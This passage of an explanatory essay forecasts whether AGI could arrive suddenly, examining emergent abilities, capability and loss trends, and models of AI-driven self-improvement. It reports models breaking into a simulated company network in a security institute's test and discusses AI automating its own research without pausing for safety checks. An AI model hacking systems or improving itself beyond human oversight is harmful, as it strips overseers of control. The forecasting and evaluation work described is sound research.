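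If Patel and Han are right, Hanson's emphasis on content looks better than it did after AlphaGo Zero. Byrnes would say that their result applies to language models, which imitate text, and that a brain-like system wouldn't need all that carefully chosen material. Their result is still a reason not to assume that a better learning rule would be enough by itself. Even people with excellent brains spend about twenty years on an education that others have carefully arranged.

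None of these experiments covers the second stage of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and solve problems. Kaplan, whose advice DeepMind corrected, is now chief science officer at Anthropic, and points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on this stage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149.

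Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and credits rapid algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) supports this with an estimate that includes the second stage. It compares the most efficiently trained models of 2023 to 2025 and finds that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold each year. Older studies of the first stage alone had found about a threefold fall. Some of that speed probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which helps developers match existing models more than surpass them.

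Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably the most important new idea in language models since the transformer. It too began with modest gains, and companies sold the early versions while they improved them. The record therefore supports the belief that a few big ideas matter most and that another may be missing, but it gives much less support to the idea that the next one will stay useless until systems built on it are nearly superhuman.

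### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of human knowledge

In 2025 Byrnes put the natural ceiling for language models at existing human knowledge. He also gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of something valuable that people had failed to find. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof. Byrnes thought that even billions might not have been enough, and that the proof might still look elegant once found.

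On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to an account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

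This refutes the ceiling as Byrnes first described it, because no human text contained the proof, which mathematicians had sought for 167 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The first proof is therefore not an isolated case that one gifted mathematician's guidance could explain.

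The hypothesis also no longer works as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite billions of dollars of effort. A system built with billions of dollars proved it 17 months after Byrnes's essay, although the company had spent most of that money on other things. So far, little suggests that the proof is simple. A version from 25 November is more than 200 times shorter but still has 76,000 lines. Proofs in Lean include many steps that mathematicians would skip, so people may yet find a short explanation.

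Part of Byrnes's point still holds. The hypothesis was true and a proof existed, but generations of very able people who badly wanted a proof didn't find one. So the failure to find a better learning algorithm is not strong evidence that none exists. The proof isn't evidence about how the cortex works.

It also doesn't test Byrnes's later version of the limit, that language models can't keep building new ideas on other new ideas for centuries without people. Mathematics suits today's training methods especially well because a computer can grade the answers. A system can get very good at proving stated conjectures without being able to decide which new concepts a field needs.

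Even so, the result makes a sudden arrival by the new-algorithm route less likely. As language models improve, the possible jump gets smaller, and a brain-like system now has to surpass models that prove famous conjectures. These models may also be able to find the missing algorithm themselves, which would not count as the new-algorithm route under the definition adopted at the start.

### Who is paying for other methods

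Investors have started funding alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence each raised roughly a billion dollars in the first half of 2026. AMI Labs, whose backers include Jeff Bezos's investment company, works on systems that learn to predict how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. Ineffable Intelligence, in which Sequoia Capital is a leading investor, aims to build AI that learns from its own experience.

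Work modelled directly on the brain gets less commercial funding. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb funds the Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes to work on safety and also supports research on the brain and AGI. Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, received a grant of a few million dollars from the Gates Foundation.

These sums are small next to the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, but they are large for research that most of the industry ignores. They make it more likely that somebody will find a better learning method soon, and less likely that it will be an obscure group with ten chips. A start-up with a billion dollars has to show its investors progress and can afford to try a half-working method at scale. An unknown team could still get there first, but it would be competing with well-funded and much better-known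 researchers.

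## Whether AI progress has been smooth so far

If AI is prone to jumps, language model progress should already have included some. Whether it has depends heavily on the measure. In November 2026, the best models were about half a year ahead of the earlier trend on one measure and more than four years ahead on another.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, but accuracy rose sharply once training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at about 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted either rise.

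In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its improvement looked smooth.

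Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% on single steps goes from usually failing the long task to usually completing it.

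Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So loss can fall smoothly while success on a task rises abruptly, often because of the scoring but sometimes for reasons nobody has fully explained.

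### A network that no model could break, until two could

Smooth progress on tests that give partial credit is not very reassuring when only complete success does damage. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

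Nobody can convert this result into years of earlier progress, because the models started from zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader measure by combining many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 on it in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September. At the index's recent pace, that 8-point gain is about seven months of progress, and it was enough to go from no successes to success every time.

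There had been some warning in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. A forecaster who had also recorded how far each failed attempt got on the harder network might have predicted the change.

### Months ahead on the index

Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training had gained 6 points a year.

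*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. The two models came out about two months apart, so the new record was only about two months ahead of the trend. That is less than Epoch AI's error range for a leading model, which is roughly 3 points either way, or two and a half months.

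The lead is larger when measured over a longer period. The top score was 156.2 in early February 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 17.8 points higher nine months later. That gain would have taken 15 months at the earlier rate, so AI was about six months ahead of its trend.

The first reasoning models were a bigger break from the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130 points in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December. At 6 points a year, this gain would have taken 2.1 years. It took six months, so o1 arrived about 1.6 years ahead of that pace.

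Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether this break was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and testing how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

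None of these jumps comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required of a jump in a historical technology. On this index, ten years of progress would be 140 points. Fable 5.2 is only 120 points above the weakest model in Epoch AI's table, a small one from 2023 that scored 54.

However, an index point isn't a fixed amount of ability, so a different scale could turn a straight line into a curve. The research nonprofit METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model whose time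 horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 will seem to leap ahead on METR's chart.

### Years ahead on pretraining loss

Developers measure pretraining loss by giving a model text it hasn't seen and recording the probability p it assigns to each piece before seeing that piece. The loss is the average of −log p, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, so progress in prediction is what we should track.

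overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures that Pachocki published for how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code. The figures (lower is better) are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The last increase looks small compared with the gap in ability between GPT-4 and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics, although reinforcement learning also contributed to that gap.

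In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nine months after the rate changed. Nine months at the new rate equals 5.3 years at the old one, which puts OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. Ten months at the new rate would equal nearly six years at the old one, a lead of about five years.

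The estimate depends on how the trend lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times the earlier speed. Over nine months, that means a lead of two to seven years over the earlier trend.

The bend in AI progress came soon after 30 November 2025, when El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that "no inflection point" had appeared. El Louadi illustrated this with a smooth curve of falling loss, but had calculated the curve from the growth of computing power and a known scaling law, so it would have looked smooth whatever the models' actual loss had done.

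### Why the lead may be smaller

The earlier rate was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, after falling by 0.08 in the roughly one year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Compared with the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the 2026 models improved about twice as fast and were eight or nine months ahead instead of 4.6 years.

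The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described the model that appeared around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the improvements that had accumulated and train on computing power it already had. If so, the bend is an example of a hardware overhang speeding up progress once a problem is solved, without a new kind of AI.

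Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December 2026, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 there too, though it is less obvious. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so the company had less catching up to do. The two companies used different texts, however, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

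The two measures also disagree about when progress sped up:

| Period | Measure | Time the gain would have taken before | Time it took | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | Capability index | 2.1 years | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| February to November 2026 | Capability index | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| February to November 2026 | OpenAI's loss | 5.3 years | 9 months | 4.6 years |

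METR finds no break in the index at the time of the bend in OpenAI's loss. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which loss doesn't measure. The 2024 break didn't show up in the loss for a similar reason. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability.

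This also happens outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models that predicted text equally well, index scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. Forecasters therefore need to track both text prediction and index scores, though even together these mainly cover the skills that developers have chosen to test.

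### Jumps inside one company

An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still running in late 2026, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled, and each took the lead after speeding up, so the industry-wide rate didn't quadruple.

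METR studied Anthropic's change more closely and found that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A year at that pace would put the company about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. METR isn't sure what caused the speed-up, and the cause matters a great deal for the self-improvement route.

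The same points can also be read differently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and saw a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but a jump with a smaller speed-up fits quite well. With so few models, even someone who has the data can't always tell a jump from a faster trend.

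### Uneven skills

AI could also pass from below human level to far above it without any sudden jump in its skills. AI Impacts calls this the uneven-skills argument. AI systems are much better than people at some things and worse at others. An AI counts as AGI only when it can do nearly everything, so the date AGI arrives depends on its weakest important skill. Its other skills will have kept improving until then, so the first system to match people at everything will far exceed them at most things.

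Suppose people score 100 on each of ten skills. An AI now scores 60 on its worst skill, 70 on the next, and so on up to 150 on its best, and it gains 10 points a year on each. It becomes an AGI after four years, when its scores run from 100 to 190 and it at least matches people on every skill. Each skill improved steadily, but the first AGI is already superhuman at nine of the ten.

AI's economic effect could grow more suddenly than its skills. If AI does a fraction f of a job almost instantly and a person does the rest at the usual speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 90% of the job makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Once AI can do the last 1%, the person's speed no longer limits the job.

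This still leaves plenty of warning. A company that has automated 90% of a job already has a very valuable product, and people would notice long before the figure reached 99%. Developers also have a strong reason to work on their systems' weakest skills, because those hold back sales, and this should make the skills less uneven.

Current systems are much better at some tasks than at others. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong. But the longer AI struggles with messy everyday work while its other skills improve, the more capable the first AGI will be when it arrives.

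Uneven skills alone wouldn't cause AGI to arrive before AI systems that could help make it safe. Systems that are superhuman at mathematics and programming before AGI could provide that help, unless judging whether an AI is safe is one of the last skills to develop.

### What to watch and what stays hidden

Progress in AI's weakest skills is probably the most important sign to watch. A forecaster could track the length of ordinary tasks that AI reliably finishes inside companies, and scores on tests that developers haven't trained for. If both started improving faster at the same time as loss and the capability index, that would be much stronger evidence of a general jump than another record in mathematics. For dangerous abilities, testers could publish how far failed attempts get, so that success doesn't come as a surprise.

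Loss provides a rough timetable for new abilities. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A company at 0.76 would get there in five or six months at the 2026 rate, or roughly three years at the earlier rate. But nobody knows which abilities will appear. When OpenAI published the graph, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would come at which level of loss. Measuring abilities after they appear is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns of this for skills used in AI research.

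Outsiders also can't measure models that companies haven't released. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year, a six-month delay would hide 14 or 15 points of progress, about three times Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record. When the company released such a model, the public would see a sudden jump even though its internal progress had been steady. Outsiders could also miss a real jump inside the company.

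Even when outside evaluators have access to a company's internal evidence, the public may not learn much from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

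A new learning method would be even harder to spot while it only works on toy problems. It would score close to zero on the capability index, and if it doesn't work by predicting text, it may have no log-perplexity. All the measures above could look smooth until the month it overtook language models.

### Whether anyone would sound an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't expect a sign that everyone agrees means AGI is near. The essay starts with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. On this view, a fire alarm both reveals a fire and lets everyone leave without looking foolish.

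Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was approaching, but he thought no single achievement would settle how close it was and experts would disagree until very late. This was partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

By 2026, worrying about AI in public no longer looked foolish, and the kind of embarrassment that kept students in the smoky room was much weaker than in 2017. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of American respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

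People still disagreed about what the possible signs of AGI meant, even after Brockman announced an "AGI era" in September. In a survey that spring, before the year's most famous proofs, the median expert forecast for AI that beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Yudkowsky was right that no event would bring agreement, but concern became widespread anyway.

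The closest thing to an agreed warning system is a proposal by Pachocki. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. This could give useful warning about language models, but the loss limits would not help with an AI that doesn't learn by predicting text.

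## Whether AI that improves AI would arrive first

AGI could also arrive suddenly without a new learning method if today's kind of AI took over AI research and each improvement sped up the search for the next. This self-improvement route is the main alternative to the new-algorithm route, and it has a head start because AI already does part of the research.

### From Good's argument to a feedback loop

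The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of AI that improves AI in 1965. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it, or how long each would take to build. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) describes a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI running on those computers did the research, each doubling would double the speed of the researchers and halve the wait for the next one. The waits would be two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed would become infinite after four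 years. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but in practice later improvements usually take more.

### How many doublings a doubling buys

Current models represent this with a number called r, the returns to software research. Software here means everything that improves AI except more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and the programs built around an AI model. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles r times.

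Once AI does the research, better software adds research labour, because the same chips can do the work of more researchers. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort yields more than enough new labour for the next doubling, and slows down if r is below 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an August 2025 report by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives a formula for the time that successive doublings take:

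next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The number p accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and competing for chips. At the report's middle value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before automation. Their middle estimate is that automation makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days.

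| Doubling of software | r = 2.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 2nd | 10.1 days | 11.0 days | 13.1 days |
| 3rd | 9.0 days | 10.6 days | 15.1 days |
| 4th | 7.9 days | 10.3 days | 17.3 days |
| 5th | 7.0 days | 9.9 days | 19.9 days |
| 10th | 3.8 days | 8.4 days | 39.7 days |
| 24th | 0.7 days | 5.1 days | 277 days |
| First 24 together | 3 months | 6 months | 5.6 years |

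Before automation, 24 doublings of software took six years, or three months each. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing power, so they count six years of software progress as three years of AI progress. With r at 0.6, the benefit of automation is gone by the 16th doubling, which again takes three months.

In the middle column, where r has the report's central value, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. Most of the speed comes from the eightfold boost at the start. Even if r were exactly 1, that boost would produce four years of AI progress in one year. For the first year, how much research speeds up when AI takes it over therefore matters more than whether r is slightly above 1.

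### What the 60% figure assumes

Daniel Eth and Davidson made the first detailed estimates of r for Forethought in March 2025 by comparing how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4.

The August report starts from a measurement in computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger clusters, and to 1.2 because the easy gains would be running out. Several of these steps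 are guesses, and their final range of 0.4 to 3.6 leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

They then ran simulations with values drawn at random from such ranges. In about 60% of them, software alone produced more than three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% more than ten years. About 40% fitted three years of progress into four months. These results depend on several conditions:

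- A company has AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person.
- The company uses it to automate all of its AI research, and never pauses for people to understand the results, check safety or assess legal risks.
- Its computing power stays constant.
- Better software keeps improving AI's abilities as much as it has in recent years.

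To get the chance of an intelligence explosion, a forecaster therefore has to multiply the 60% by the chance that a company builds such AI and uses it without stopping. The 60% is too low in one respect, because it assumes constant computing power and companies would surely keep buying chips. It could be too high in another, because less capable AI may find the easiest improvements before full automation, although the result held up in a version of the model that allows for this.

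The simulations also assume that software has a limit, between 6 and 16 years of progress away, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so the acceleration in the table's middle column wouldn't last.

AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years ahead of the previous trend as a moderate discontinuity. Even ten years of progress in one year would fall just short, because it would be only nine years ahead. Self-improving AI could therefore progress far too fast for safety researchers without the jump being historically unprecedented.

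### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. He compares research to fishing, which gets harder once the easy fish have been caught. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the same pace from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose about 18-fold.

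The chip example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled about four times. That makes r roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, yet each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. Spending on factories also grew, so research wasn't responsible for all of the improvement, but diminishing returns don't imply an r below 1.

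Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing resources. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in rating. But Ord points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so the same rise is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Davidson and Houlden avoid some of this problem by measuring gains in years of recent progress instead of units of intelligence.

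Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will soon be several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Three years of progress in one year might be a small step by his standard, but it could still be too fast for safety researchers to keep up. His argument is therefore much stronger against Good's intelligence explosion than against a sudden AGI.

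### The time each cycle takes

The formula for r treats improvement as continuous. Ord objects that AI improves in cycles. A system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose an AI starts at level 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current level. If growth were continuous, as in the equation from Bostrom's relation, the AI's level would reach infinity by the end of the first cycle. If growth happens in separate steps, the level rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each cycle adds, unless the cycles shorten towards zero quickly enough.

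The time each cycle of improvement takes probably can't shrink indefinitely. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and developing a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the programs around itself in seconds, but it soon runs out of gains if nothing else changes. Ord expects growth to speed up while cycles get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

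Progress by this route could still be sudden. With three-month cycles, the AI in the example would go from 1 to 1,806 in a year. Ord's result counts much more against Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would take minutes or days, than against a takeoff of several months.

Training may be the slowest part of the cycle for language models. Eth and Davidson accept that training each new generation could take months, but argue that better algorithms also make training faster. A company that makes training ten times as efficient could repeat a 100-day run in ten days. But the resulting model would be no better, so the company has to divide each efficiency gain between faster training and a more capable model. A version of the August 2025 model that includes this tradeoff gives much the same results.

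Experiments are a more serious obstacle. Replacing each researcher with 30 systems that think 30 times as fast gives a company 900 times as much labour, but no more chips on which to test ideas. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast adds a factor of 5.5. The combined speed-up is 15-fold, but Davidson and Houlden cautiously used 8 as their middle value. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power.

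These estimates assume that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution. If little substitution is possible, most of the 900-fold increase in labour would be wasted. The history of the transformer is also a reason for caution, because its biggest advantages appeared only in very large training runs, and a company can't learn about such advantages from many small runs.

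### Two conditions instead of one

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, thinks that using a single r obscures an important distinction. In the usual model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures.

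The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have wide ranges that include values below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

The largest uncertainty is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The prices of open models suggest that better algorithms raised this efficiency 3.2-fold a year, but the figure is about 9% a year if only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale count. Dividing each rate by the growth in research staff gives efficiency returns of about 1.4 and 0.1, respectively. An explosion is quite possible at the higher value but out of the question at the lower one.

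Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It also assumes that AI never fully automates research, and it treats better judgement about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency. These two simplifications could have the opposite effect.

### How much of the research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. The main result was that AI systems completed 26% of this work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Alan Chan and a large group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki highlighted this result in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D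 Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* in September 2026. They added that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take the company's staff days.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up the remaining work, so the real effect is larger. Anthropic judged in August that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

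*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the blogger invertedpassion (2026), reports that METR attributes most of the recent near-doubling of Anthropic's pace to the company's own use of AI, though not with certainty. The blogger also warns that Anthropic has a reason to show acceleration ahead of its stock market listing.

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster who foresaw the rapid fall in the price of solar power, is among the sceptics. In September, after a long private debate with the economist Noah Smith, he wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which Smith published on his blog. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work, described in the previous section, suggests that forecasts of self-improvement could go wrong because many of them infer how much research AI can do from its results on tidy test tasks.

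Tadepalli's estimate for capability does this. It uses METR's time horizons and implies that AI takes over about 92% of the remaining human work each year. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. At that rate, AI would take over about half of the remaining work in a year. Using that rate in Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1. Two figures from one company are thin evidence, and the pace may be rising. But they suggest that capability could impede an explosion as easily as efficiency could.

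### Patel's case for an early explosion

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who also worked on the study of training data described earlier, changed his mind in the other direction. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks AI will then become at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

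In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with critics that current AI is still poor at most jobs. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that AI needs to be excellent only at AI research, because discoveries there tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods now help in many other fields. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

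Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures. Developers can check how well a model predicts unseen text, which has improved much faster in 2026, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could even test whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

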